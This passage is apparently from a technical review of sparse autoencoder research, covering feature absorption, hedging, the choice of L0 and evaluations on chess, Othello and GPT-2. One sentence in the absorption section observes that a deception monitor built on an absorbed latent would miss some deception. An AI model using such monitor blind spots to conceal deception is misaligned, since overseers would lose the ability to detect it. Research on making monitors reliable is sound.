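Replacing C's latent with a composite latent for A and B causes a reconstruction error every time C occurs, so it lowers the average loss only if C is rare enough. Suppose the features have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and C always occurs by itself. Allowing for shrinkage, a latent whose correct strength is *s* adds λ*s* − λ²/4 to the loss. With λ = 0.1, separate latents for A and B add 0.195 when both are present, while a single composite latent of strength √2 adds 0.139. Each occurrence of C adds 1 if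 C has no latent, compared with 0.0975 if it has one. The composite dictionary therefore has the lower loss once A and B occur together more than about 16 times as often as C.

Till argues that widening the SAE may not prevent merging, because the extra latents may go to more combinations, such as A and B in different proportions, before any go to a rare feature. Lowering λ weakens the incentive to combine features but also makes the code less sparse, and there may be no value of λ that gives both sparse and uncombined latents.

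Till also used the argument to reinterpret feature splitting. Bricken's team had found many latents that each responded to the word "the" in a particular kind of text, such as mathematics or physics, and wider SAEs made finer distinctions. They suggested that the model has many closely related features. Till suggested that the model might instead have only one feature for "the" and others for the subject of the text, and that the SAE combines them. Both explanations predict splitting, so observing it isn't enough to tell which is right.

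### Three colors and three shapes

No feature has to go missing for composites to win. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colors and three shapes, with one of each in every input. If the six directions are perpendicular and all strengths are 1, the two natural dictionaries compare as follows:

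| Dictionary | Latents | L0 | Sum of activations (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per color and per shape | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| One latent per combination | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

The 1.41 is √2, the length of the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so the nine-latent one lies directly to the left of the other on a frontier plot and counts as better. Giving the six-latent dictionary three more latents to match the widths would not help it, because it has no features left to represent. Description length also favors the nine-latent dictionary. At 7 bits per activation strength, the formula gives 19.2 bits for the six-latent dictionary and 10.2 for the nine-latent one.

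Reading the latents would not expose the problem. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (2024) points out that a latent can respond to a single clear meaning and still not be a basic unit. A human rater would probably mark a "blue square" latent as perfectly interpretable. But someone studying how the model uses the color blue would have to notice that three separate latents involve it.

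The argument is weaker when strengths vary, because a composite latent adds its color and shape in a fixed proportion and cannot match both if their strengths change independently. If each strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best single composite leaves one-eighth of the activations' squared length unexplained.

Whether the objective rewards merging also depends on how many features are active at once. Suppose two groups have nine features each, and exactly three from each group are active on every input. A dictionary with one latent per feature has 18 latents, six of them active. A dictionary with one latent for each of the 81 pairs across the groups, which fires when both features are active, has nine active latents, so L0 now favors the separate features. The L1 penalty still favors the pairs, because each active latent needs a strength of only 0.47, for a total of 4.24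 instead of 6. L1, the usual training penalty, can therefore reward merging even when L0, the quantity it approximates, does not.

### A toy model whose right answer was in dispute

In March 2024, researchers tested Till's argument on four features in two pairs (x₁ and x₂, y₁ and y₂). Every input contained one feature from each pair. They first trained a small network to store the features in two dimensions. The network placed the members of each pair in opposite directions, with the two pairs on perpendicular axes. They then trained SAEs on the network's activations.

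In the first dataset, the two features in an input always had equal strength. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals, which lie halfway between an x feature and a y feature. Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one found any of the original features, and changing the learning rate or λ did not reliably help. In a second dataset, the strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly.

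Commenters objected that the diagonals were the principal directions of the data, so the SAEs might have been right. This objection is hard to answer for the first dataset, because every activation lies on a diagonal. Four features pointing along the diagonals would have produced exactly the same data, so no method could recover the original axes from it. The researchers conceded that the true features of this dataset were not the ones they had claimed, and that the SAEs were not really learning composites there. They also came to doubt that pairs of this kind were the best way to study composition.

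The second dataset is a stronger example. Its activations fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original axes. The square's shape reveals those axes, and independent component analysis could in principle recover them, although the square has no principal directions because its variance is the same in every direction. But the L1 penalty is lower on average for latents along the diagonals. To reconstruct a point with strengths *a* and *b*, the activations of latents along the axes must sum to *a* + *b*, which averages 1. The activations of latents along the diagonals must sum to √2 times the larger of the two strengths, which averages 0.94. Both codes generally use two latents at a time, so the penalty selects the wrong directions without making the code any sparser.

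The researchers also tried inputs of which 75% contained only one feature. More SAEs found the original features, but still not reliably. The penalty can't have caused these failures, because L1 averages about 0.63 along the axes and 0.77 along the diagonals. The SAEs that failed probably got stuck during training, which may be more common with so few dimensions.

Till had proposed an extra penalty on decoder directions that lie close together to fix this. It made no difference in this toy model. The diagonals are at right angles to each other, just as the axes are, so the penalty is the same for both sets of directions.

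### Parents and children

Composition takes extra latents when features are independent, but not when they form a hierarchy. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call one feature the parent of another if it is active whenever the other, its child, is active. In their example, the feature "starts with S" is the parent of a feature for the word "short", because "short" always starts with S.

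Suppose both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions of length 1. With a latent for each, the word "short" activates two latents, so L0 and L1 are both 2. Now suppose the child's latent adds both directions to the reconstruction, and the parent's latent is inactive when the child is present. L0 falls to 1 and L1 to 1.41 on "short", and nothing changes on other words that start with S. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases.

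This merged dictionary needs no additional latents because the child never occurs without the parent. The pair can produce only two nonzero activations, the parent alone and the parent with the child, so two latents are enough to give each its own. Two independent features can produce three, because either can occur alone or both can occur together.

No exact dictionary of any width can have a lower L1 than the merged dictionary. The activations needed to build an input from unit vectors must sum to at least the input's length, and the merged dictionary reaches that minimum on every input. Because both dictionaries have zero error, even a very small sparsity penalty gives the merged one a lower loss. Choosing λ more carefully therefore can't prevent absorption in this idealized case.

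### Absorption in a trained SAE

Chanin's team checked that training produces this result. They created four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, all with strength 1, and trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million activations. One feature occurred 25% of the time, and each of the other three occurred 5% of the time. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly.

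They then changed one thing. One of the rarer features could now occur only when the common feature was present, though it still occurred 5% of the time overall. The SAE's latents for the two unrelated features stayed correct, but those for the parent and child became:

| Latent | Fires when | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | The parent is present and the child is absent | The parent's direction |
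| Child's | The child is present | The parent's and child's directions together |

When both features were present, only the child's latent fired, with a strength of about 1.42, close to the predicted √2. Across all inputs, merging lowers the two features' contribution to L0 from 0.30 to 0.25 and to L1 from 0.30 to 0.27.

A person inspecting the parent's latent could easily miss the problem, because its decoder direction is exactly right and it fires only on inputs that contain the parent. Its only errors are failures to fire when the parent is present, and these never show up in a list of the inputs that activate it most strongly. If the feature were deception instead of a first letter, a monitor built on this latent would miss certain kinds of deception.

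### Why less sparsity loss means more absorption

An appendix to the paper proves that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. Write **p** and **c** for the directions of the parent and child, and let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The proof considers SAEs with these weights and no biases:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | **p** − δ**c** | **p** |
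| Child's | **c** | **c** + δ**p** |

The first step is to show that δ makes no difference to the reconstruction. If only the parent is present, its latent has activation 1 and the child's has activation 0, which gives **p**. If both are present, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{p}+(\mathbf{c}+\delta\,\mathbf{p})=\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$$

The child never occurs alone, so these cases and the empty input are the only ones to check, and the error is always zero.

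The second step adds up the activations. If the parent occurs alone with probability P₁ and with the child with probability P₂, the average sum is P₁ + P₂(2 − δ). This sum falls by P₂ for each unit increase in δ, so more absorption always lowers the loss as long as the child sometimes occurs.

The proof leaves the length of the child's decoder direction free, and that length grows from 1 to √2 as δ rises. SAE training normally fixes it at 1. With that correction, the activations on a parent-and-child input sum to

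$$1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls from 2 to 1.41, not from 2 to 1. It still falls all the way, so the conclusion holds. L0 behaves differently along this path. It stays at 2 until δ reaches 1, then drops to 1. The L1 penalty rewards each small step toward absorption, so gradient descent can get there gradually.

The proof only compares SAEs within one family of weights, and doesn't show that training must produce an SAE in that family. The toy experiment provides evidence that it does, and the lower bound on L1 rules out a better exact solution outside the family.

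Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also use the word absorption but analyze a different kind of merging, in which a parent latent replaces its children's latents altogether. In their model, each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a perpendicular part of length α that belongs to that child alone. If *k* children are active, representing each exactly costs λ*k*. A single parent latent costs λ but loses the distinct parts, for an error of α²*k*. The parent alone is cheaper when

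$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With α = 0.5 and three active children, for example, the threshold is 0.375. A direct comparison of the two losses on artificial data agreed with this prediction in all 30 settings, but that mostly confirms the algebra. The TopK SAEs that Zhang's team trained switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. This kind of merging increases reconstruction error, so a frontier plot would at least reflect it, whereas the absorption that Chanin's team found does not increase reconstruction error.

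### Varying strengths and imperfect hierarchies

Real features are unlikely to have the same strength every time. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary slightly around 1, they found what they call partial absorption. With both features at strength 1, the child's latent had an activation of 1.27 and the parent's 0.22. With the parent at 0.9, its latent fell to 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not fire. The child's latent adds the two directions in a fixed proportion, and the parent's latent adds the rest when the parent is stronger than that proportion provides. So the parent's latent still fires on some inputs that contain the child, but its activation is much lower than the parent's strength.

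Features can also merge when the hierarchy is not strict. In another version, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The parent's latent then had an activation of 1.00 when the parent was alone but only 0.67 when the child was also present. A latent that adds both directions now makes an error when the child occurs alone, so the amount of merging depends on the weight of the sparsity penalty. In a similar experiment with a penalty four times as large, the parent's latent did not activate at all when the child was present.

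*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found no absorption when two features were only loosely correlated. One feature occurred 20% of the time when the other was present and 10% of the time when it was absent, and an SAE with a latent for each recovered both correctly. Many concepts in language are correlated to some degree, and the toy models do not show that every such correlation leads to absorption.

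Absorption also occurs without an L1 penalty. Chanin's original team trained a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 on 12 features, including one parent and one child, and found the same pattern. If an SAE has a fixed number of active latents, merging frees one of them to represent something else, which lowers the reconstruction error. But k was slightly too small in this experiment. The stated frequencies imply an average of 2.14 active features per input, so a correct dictionary could not represent them all with two latents. Merging the parent and child lowers the average to 1.90. The experiment shows that TopK-style training can cause absorption, but not that it would do so with enough active latents.

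### Sharing weights between encoder and decoder

Absorption depends on a mismatch between the encoder and decoder. The parent's latent needs a negative child component in its encoder, so that it turns off when the child feature is present, but not in its decoder. The child's latent has to add the parent's direction without detecting it. This suggests tying the weights as a simple remedy, so that each latent uses the same direction to detect a feature and to write it into the reconstruction. Some early SAEs for language models used tied weights, but most later designs do not.

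With tied weights, the merged solution no longer works. A latent pointing halfway between the parent and child would have an activation of 0.71 when the parent occurred alone, when it should be inactive. A bias could reduce that activation to zero, but would also make the latent's activation too weak when the child was present. Separate latents for the parent and child still reconstruct everything exactly. Tying the weights removed absorption in the four-feature toy model. It also removed absorption with ten features in nine dimensions, where the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, though the reconstruction was then no longer perfect.

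Tied weights also helped when the SAE was too wide. An ordinary SAE with eight latents for four independent features used one of the extra latents for a combination of two features, much as Till had predicted. A tied SAE of the same width learned the four features and left the other four latents unused.

The remedy fails when there are too few latents. In one toy model with 20 features and five latents, a tied SAE learned the five features that contributed most to the squared error, as long as all the features were independent. When another feature occurred whenever either of two learned features did, the SAE had no latent for it and mixed its direction into the latents for those two.

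*Feature Hedging* traces this kind of mixing to the reconstruction loss. Suppose a tied SAE has one latent and no biases, and a parent feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%. The latent cannot represent both features, and the squared error is lowest when it points about 17° away from the parent's direction, toward the child's. Increasing the L1 penalty does not correct this, because the child never occurs without the parent, so including some of the child's direction doesn't make the latent fire more often.

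Hedging, as the paper calls it, gets worse as SAEs get narrower, unlike absorption, which gets worse with width. SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, which may be why tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed problems that looked like absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries must each reconstruct the activation on their own, reduce absorption but increase hedging because the innermost dictionaries are small.

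### Merged latents as a failure of training

The arguments so far are about which dictionary has the lowest loss, but training can also get stuck before it reaches that dictionary. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) studies partial minima, which are points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss, at least while each latent keeps responding to the same features. The paper proves that such points exist for a wide range of dictionaries in which one latent responds to several features.

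Some of these dictionaries resemble absorption. In the paper's example, one latent responds to golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds, while border collies have a separate latent. Tang's team proves that if an encoder can group all the breeds under one latent, it can also group them with at least one breed left out. This explains how an SAE might end up with an arbitrary exception, but not why training would favor one. The analysis also assumes that features rarely occur together, whereas the sparsity argument depends on a parent and child feature being active together.

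Another explanation, from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is that features that do not overlap are easier to recover. The general feature "blue" is active whenever "blue circle", "blue square" or "blue triangle" is, so it overlaps with all three, and an SAE is more likely to find the specific features than the general one. Unlike the arithmetic for parents and children, this explanation is only partial, as the paper acknowledges.

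### What a language model might do differently

In a toy model, the researcher decides what the features are. In Chanin's experiment, the parent's direction is present in every activation that contains the child's, so a latent that merges them is wrong by construction. A language model processing "short" might likewise add a direction for "starts with S" to one for the word, or it might have a single direction for the word and compute the first letter later, if needed. In the second case, a latent for "short" that overlapped with "starts with S" would not have absorbed anything.

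The same doubt applies to colors and shapes. A model could have separate features for "blue" and "square", or it could have a feature for "blue square" because later layers use the combination. The sparsest description of the activations may not be the one the model uses, and an SAE trained on a single layer has no information about what later layers do. Neither sparsity nor the toy models can therefore establish whether a composite latent is right or wrong.

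Toy models also can't show how common merging is. That depends on how often real features occur together, how much their strengths vary, and how many latents the SAE has, and nobody knows the first two for a language model. Outside toy models, Chanin's team found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found both complete and partial absorption in SAEs trained on visual data. But to show that a particular latent has absorbed a feature, researchers need evidence about the model as well as the SAE. For the "short" latent, they can remove the "starts with S" direction from what the latent adds to the activation and check whether the model can still name the word's first letter.

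## When the correct dictionary loses: choosing the number of active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that an SAE's L0 should equal the number of features active at once, and that when L0 is lower, a dictionary that mixes features reconstructs better than the correct one. The paper disputes two assumptions behind ranking SAEs on a frontier plot. The first is that, of two SAEs with the same L0, the one that reconstructs better is the better SAE. The second is that L0 has no correct value, so a researcher who picks 50 instead of 100 gives up some reconstruction but gets equally meaningful latents.

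### A correct SAE with a worse score

Their main toy model has 50 features with perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions. The most common feature occurs on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%. About 11 features are active at once, which the paper calls the true L0. Random correlations make some pairs of features occur together more often than chance and others less often. Because the researchers chose the features, they could build by hand an SAE whose 50 latents match those features exactly. They compared it with BatchTopK SAEs of the same width, trained at various values of L0.

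At an L0 of 5, the hand-built SAE, which has the correct dictionary, had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE's was 2.73. A typical input has 11 active features, so with five latents the correct SAE has to leave out about six. Each omitted feature adds its squared strength to the error. That averages a little under 1 because the strongest features get the latents. The trained SAE has a lower error because each of its latents contains parts of several features. At an L0 of 1 or 2, its latents barely resembled the true features, but its error was still lower than the correct SAE's. At an L0 of 11, training recovered all 50 features.

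A frontier plot would therefore rank the correct SAE below the trained one at every L0 under 11. The two are equally good at 11, so the plot misleads only below the true L0, which nobody knows for a language model.

In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct dictionary and training still moved it to a wrong one, so these wrong dictionaries are not just the result of training getting stuck. The data had five features, each occurring on 40% of inputs, and one was positively correlated with the other four. Two features were active on average, but the SAE was trained with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the correlated feature's direction, but none of one another's. When the correlations were negative, these latents picked up a negative amount of that direction instead. In a language model, a latent for French poetry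 might similarly contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", even though a negative amount of "Harry Potter" may not correspond to any concept. Training improved the reconstruction while making the latents worse, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law on a small scale.

### Why too few active latents reward mixing

Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and strength 1. On some inputs both are present, but the limit on active latents leaves room only for A's latent. Now tilt that latent slightly toward B, so that it points along A + εB. With ε = 0.1, the squared error changes as follows:

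| Input | Correct latent | Tilted latent |
|---|---|---|
| A and B present, only A's latent fires | 1 | 0.80 |
| A present, B absent | 0 | 0.01 |
| A and B present, both latents fire | 0 | 0.02 |

The reduction in error in the top row is proportional to ε, but the increases in the other two rows grow with ε². A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error whenever the top row occurs. If the two latents never fire together, a tilt of 0.1 lowers the average error as long as the top row is at least a twentieth as common as the middle one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, for any number of perpendicular features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if L0 is too low, so gradient descent moves away from it.

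Their proof leaves out the SAE's biases, and without them the best small tilt is always toward B. They say that negative correlation reverses the direction, but this doesn't follow from their algebra, since both strengths are positive. The decoder bias is a likely explanation for the reversal. It can add the average amount of B to every reconstruction, so A's latent only has to correct for departures from that average. The correction is positive if B is more common than usual when A is present, negative if it is less common, and zero if the two are independent. This fits the small experiment, in which uncorrelated features did not mix. Chanin and colleagues had already seen a bias behave this way in *Feature Hedging*. When their SAE had no latent for a feature that occurred on 20% of inputs, the decoder bias learned that feature's direction with a strength of 0.2.

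### Why too many active latents also cause mixing

If L0 is too high, many dictionaries can reconstruct the data equally well. Suppose each input contains only A or only B, but the SAE may use two latents per input. Latents along 2A − B and 2B − A can reconstruct A exactly, as two-thirds of the first vector plus one-third of the second, and B with the weights swapped. The correct dictionary also has zero error, so minimizing reconstruction error does not favor the correct directions.

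An L0 that is too high does different damage from one that is too low. In the 50-feature model, many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas every latent was affected at an L0 of 5. A blog post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, describes a similar model with 20 features, about five of them active at once. When L0 was too low, the latents for common features broke first, and when it was too high, those for rare features were damaged more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that an SAE still learned the correct features if its L0 started at 20 and fell gradually to 11, but many latents stayed wrong if it started at 2 and rose to 11.

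The blog post proposes training one SAE on two reconstruction errors, one with four active latents and one with eight. With equal weights, some mixing remained. With 20 times as much weight on the eight-latent error, the SAE recovered every feature, although neither four nor eight was the true L0. But the researchers could see which weight worked because they already knew the features.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives separate evidence that a high L0 is harmful. Its toy network stores 32 features in eight dimensions, with each feature absent 95% of the time, so only about 1.6 are active on average. Lowering the L0 of SAEs trained with an L1 penalty from 14.7 to 4.4 made the reconstruction error more than four times as large, but raised the share of well-represented features recovered from 15% to 77%. A TopK SAE with an L0 of about 13 had roughly a tenth of the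 error of L1 SAEs at comparable sparsity, yet it recovered only 11% of these features, which was no better than the L1 SAEs.

### Hedging and absorption

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the mixing at low L0 a version of feature hedging, caused by too few active latents instead of too narrow a dictionary. Hedging differs from absorption in several ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
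| What rewards it | Sparsity | Reconstruction |
| Relation it needs between features | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Effect on a latent | Encoder and decoder disagree | Encoder and decoder both contain the mixture |
| When it gets worse | As the SAE gets wider | As the SAE gets narrower or L0 falls too low |

A stronger L1 penalty sometimes helps with hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty stopped a single latent from mixing two positively correlated features that could each occur alone, because the mixed latent would have fired more often. The penalty did not help when the features were negatively correlated, because adding a negative amount of a feature doesn't make the latent fire more.

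One test for hedging in language models adds 64 latents to a trained SAE and continues training it, alongside a copy without the extra latents. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should move more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536. In one example, a new latent fired on CSS files linked from web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

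L0 had only a small effect on this measure, mainly at very low values in BatchTopK SAEs. This doesn't necessarily contradict *Sparse but Wrong*, because the test adds latents without allowing more of them to fire at once, so it can reveal mixing that a wider dictionary reduces but may miss mixing that only a higher L0 would reduce.

*HiPACE* reports little sign of hedging in an SAE trained on Pythia-160M. The researchers compared the encoder and decoder directions of the main latents for 50 families of related words and found an average cosine similarity of 0.94. However, hedging puts the same mixture into both directions, so a high similarity can't rule it out. The result is better evidence against strong absorption.

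### An indicator for the right L0

On a real model, researchers have no correct SAE to compare against. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking at the decoder. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions should overlap more than they otherwise would. The indicator is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the N latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\rvert$$

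For example, if two otherwise perpendicular latents each contain a shared feature with weight 0.2, their cosine similarity is 0.04 instead of zero. In the 50-feature model, the indicator was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs gave a similar curve, and their training settled near an L0 of 11 across a wide range of sparsity penalties, even though the researchers didn't set that value.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and compared the indicator with k-sparse probing on more than 100 tasks. On Llama, the indicator had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it was high at low L0 and then nearly flat over a wide range of L0. In both models, the curve bent at an L0 of about 200, and probing worked best near that value. On layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was again around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs, and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs.

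The agreement is encouraging because the indicator uses no labels, but it is only approximate, since the researchers rely on the minimum of some curves and the bend in others. They say the indicator is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best one. An earlier version of the paper also tried an indicator based on how strongly activations project onto the decoder directions. It agreed better with probes that used 16 latents, while cosine similarity agreed better with probes that used one. Karvonen and colleagues also found in SAEBench that the best L0 depends on the task. Related features may also have similar directions in a language model, in which case a correct dictionary would not have the lowest possible cosine similarity.

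The paper also claims that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. Most public SAEs listed on the website Neuronpedia with a recorded L0 have a value below 100, while the researchers consider 200 to 250 right for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. This is good reason to doubt very sparse SAEs on that layer. It is weaker evidence about the others, because the list covers many models and layers, and the researchers tested only a few layers of two models. A smaller model might have fewer features active at once, and so need a lower L0.

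### Does a language model have one true L0?

The researchers' own results suggest that a single L0 may not suit every latent. They measured how strongly inputs projected onto the decoder directions of SAEs trained on layer 12. At an L0 of 750, most projections were closer to zero than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a new group of very large projections also appeared. They think 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others. This would also explain why JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK in probing at high L0.

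The number of active features probably varies between tokens too. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) gives the example that a handwritten 1 may take fewer latents to reconstruct than an 8. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to estimate how complex a text is and allows more active latents for more complex text. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns the number for each input during training, but requires more compute.

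The argument for mixing still works if L0 varies by token, but it then applies to each token separately. The problem arises when a token has more active features than the SAE may use on it. Under the proof's assumptions, this can happen to a TopK SAE even if k equals the average number of active features, because some tokens will have more than the average. BatchTopK avoids the problem in the toy models, where the number of active features varies by input, because it fixes only the average number of active latents. However, the right average does not guarantee the right number on each token.

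It may also be unclear which features count as active. If an activation contains a few strong features and hundreds of faint ones, the true L0 depends on how strong a feature must be to count. A commenter on the blog post raised a related case, in which there are nearly endless features of decreasing importance. The reply was that the number active at any one time should still be small. This is plausible, but the toy models assume it. Even when the features are known, the best L0 may depend on the purpose. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that changing L0 trades false alarms against missed cases.

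The best L0 can depend on the SAE's design as well as the model. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* adds a small rank-24 component to an SAE to handle structure that is present on most tokens. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this removed up to 84% of the latents that fired very often and improved probing at the same L0. Some of the roughly 200 active latents that an ordinary SAE seems to need at that layer may therefore represent this dense structure rather than separate concepts.

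Even with the correct L0, an SAE may fail to recover the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gave SAEs the true L0 and the true number of latents in a harder test, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. A BatchTopK SAE explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered only three features, while a TopK SAE recovered nearly all 3,200.

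## Tests on systems whose features are known

When a system's features are known, researchers can check whether SAEs that score well on sparsity and reconstruction also recover those features. Toy models allow this check, but their data are far simpler than a language model's activations. Researchers have since run it on networks that play board games, on one narrow task in GPT-2 small, and on synthetic data with thousands of features.

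### Chess and Othello

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models trained only on game records, one on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The records list the moves but don't show the board. Even so, the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from its activations almost perfectly. The board state is therefore a good candidate for something the model represents, and a short program can compute the true state at any point in a game.

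The researchers listed yes-or-no properties of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and Othello has 128. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways, both of which use a standard measure called F1. If a latent serves as a detector for a property, its precision P is the share of its firings that are correct, and its recall R is the share of true cases on which it fires. Then

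$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A latent that fires only on boards with a knight on f3, but on just 30% of them, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.3 and an F1 of 0.46.

The first score, coverage, finds the best latent for each property and averages the results over the set G of properties:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\ \max_{t,\,i}\ F_1(\text{latent } i \text{ at threshold } t;\ g)$$

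The threshold t is the fraction of its maximum activation that a latent must exceed to count as firing.

The second score, board reconstruction, measures how much of the board one can work out from all the latents together. On 1,000 games, the researchers noted which properties each latent predicted with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they marked a property as present whenever any of its latents fired, and compared the resulting board with the real one using F1. The best scores were:

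| | Chess: coverage | Chess: board reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The low scores in the last row show that the SAEs succeeded because of what the models had learned. Board reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents are composite, meaning that they respond to a configuration of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. A composite latent predicts each piece in its configuration with high precision but low recall. These latents preserve most of the information about the board, even though few latents represent one piece on one square.

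The new scores also distinguished SAEs that looked alike on the frontier plot. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on L0 and loss recovered, but the wider ones had better coverage and board reconstruction. Part of this advantage may come from how coverage is calculated, since it uses the best latent for each property and a wider SAE has more latents to choose from. Although the frontier did not help in choosing a width, it was a useful guide to sparsity, because both new scores were highest near its elbow, where adding more active latents stops improving the reconstruction much.

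### Changing the penalty during training

Karvonen and colleagues also introduced a training method, p-annealing, which replaces the L1 penalty with

$$\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})^{p}$$

Training starts with p at 1, which gives the L1 penalty, and gradually lowers p to 0.2. As p approaches zero, the penalty on an active latent depends less on how strongly it activates, so the total penalty comes closer to counting active latents. For example, one latent with an activation of 1 always adds 1 to the penalty. Two latents with activations of 0.5 each add 1 in total when p is 1, but 1.74 when p is 0.2. The method lowers p gradually because training with a low p from the beginning tends to get stuck in poor solutions. It also adjusts λ during training, because changing p would otherwise change the size of the penalty.

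SAEs trained with p-annealing beat ordinary ones on both the sparsity-reconstruction frontier and coverage. On chess, Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than ordinary SAEs trained with p-annealing, but the two had similar coverage. The weak form of Goodhart's law would predict a better frontier score without better coverage, though this comparison involves only one pair of designs.

### Which properties belong on the list

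An SAE can get a respectable coverage score on a common property without detecting it. The researchers also scored chess concepts such as pins, forks and the ability to give check. For "the player to move can give check", the best latent had an F1 of 0.54, but the best latent from the model with random weights had 0.52. A latent that is always on would also get 0.52 if the property held in 35% of positions. For forks, where one piece attacks two others, the best latent had an F1 of 0.38, compared with 0.07 for random weights. A linear probe scored only 0.68 on forks, so the model may not represent them as a direction, in which case the SAE could hardly have found one.

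The list also has to describe the board the way the model represents it. Earlier research had found that linear probes on these models fail to classify pieces as "white" or "black" but succeed in classifying them as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Karvonen's team therefore used only activations from just before White's move. One of their latents fired for a knight on e2 when Black was to move and for a knight on e7 when White was to move. In both cases, the latent appears to detect an opponent's knight one square in front of its back rank. Someone scoring it against a list of fixed squares would have concluded that it mixed two unrelated properties.

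### A dictionary made from labels

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied the language model GPT-2 small on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced this ability to 26 attention heads and worked out roughly what information the heads pass to one another. The attributes of the sentence that matter are the repeated name (John), the other name (Mary), and which of the two comes first.

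Makelov's team did not simply assume that an SAE should have latents for these attributes. They first used labeled sentences to build a supervised dictionary and checked that it worked. Its vector for a value v of an attribute, such as "the other name is Mary", is the average activation on sentences with that value minus the average on all sentences:

$$\mathbf{u}_v=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mid \text{attribute}=v]-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]$$

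The dictionary reconstructs an activation as the overall average plus three such vectors, one per attribute. This shows how well three active vectors can do on the task. If an SAE does much worse, the reason cannot be that no good sparse dictionary exists.

The researchers compared SAEs with it in three ways. To test approximation, they replaced the relevant activations with reconstructions and measured how much higher the model still scored "Mary" than "John". They also kept the reconstruction error and replaced the reconstruction with the average activation. If the reconstruction had captured all the information relevant to the task, the model should then do as badly as it does with the average alone.

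To test control, the researchers tried to change one attribute inside the model without disturbing the others. With the supervised dictionary, changing Mary to Alex means subtracting one vector and adding another. With an SAE, nobody knows in advance which latents to change, so an algorithm chose up to k latents to remove or add to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from a sentence with Alex in place of Mary. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same token as it did with the real activation from the altered sentence. The test requires only that a few latents together can change one of the researchers' attributes, so the latents don't have to match those attributes.

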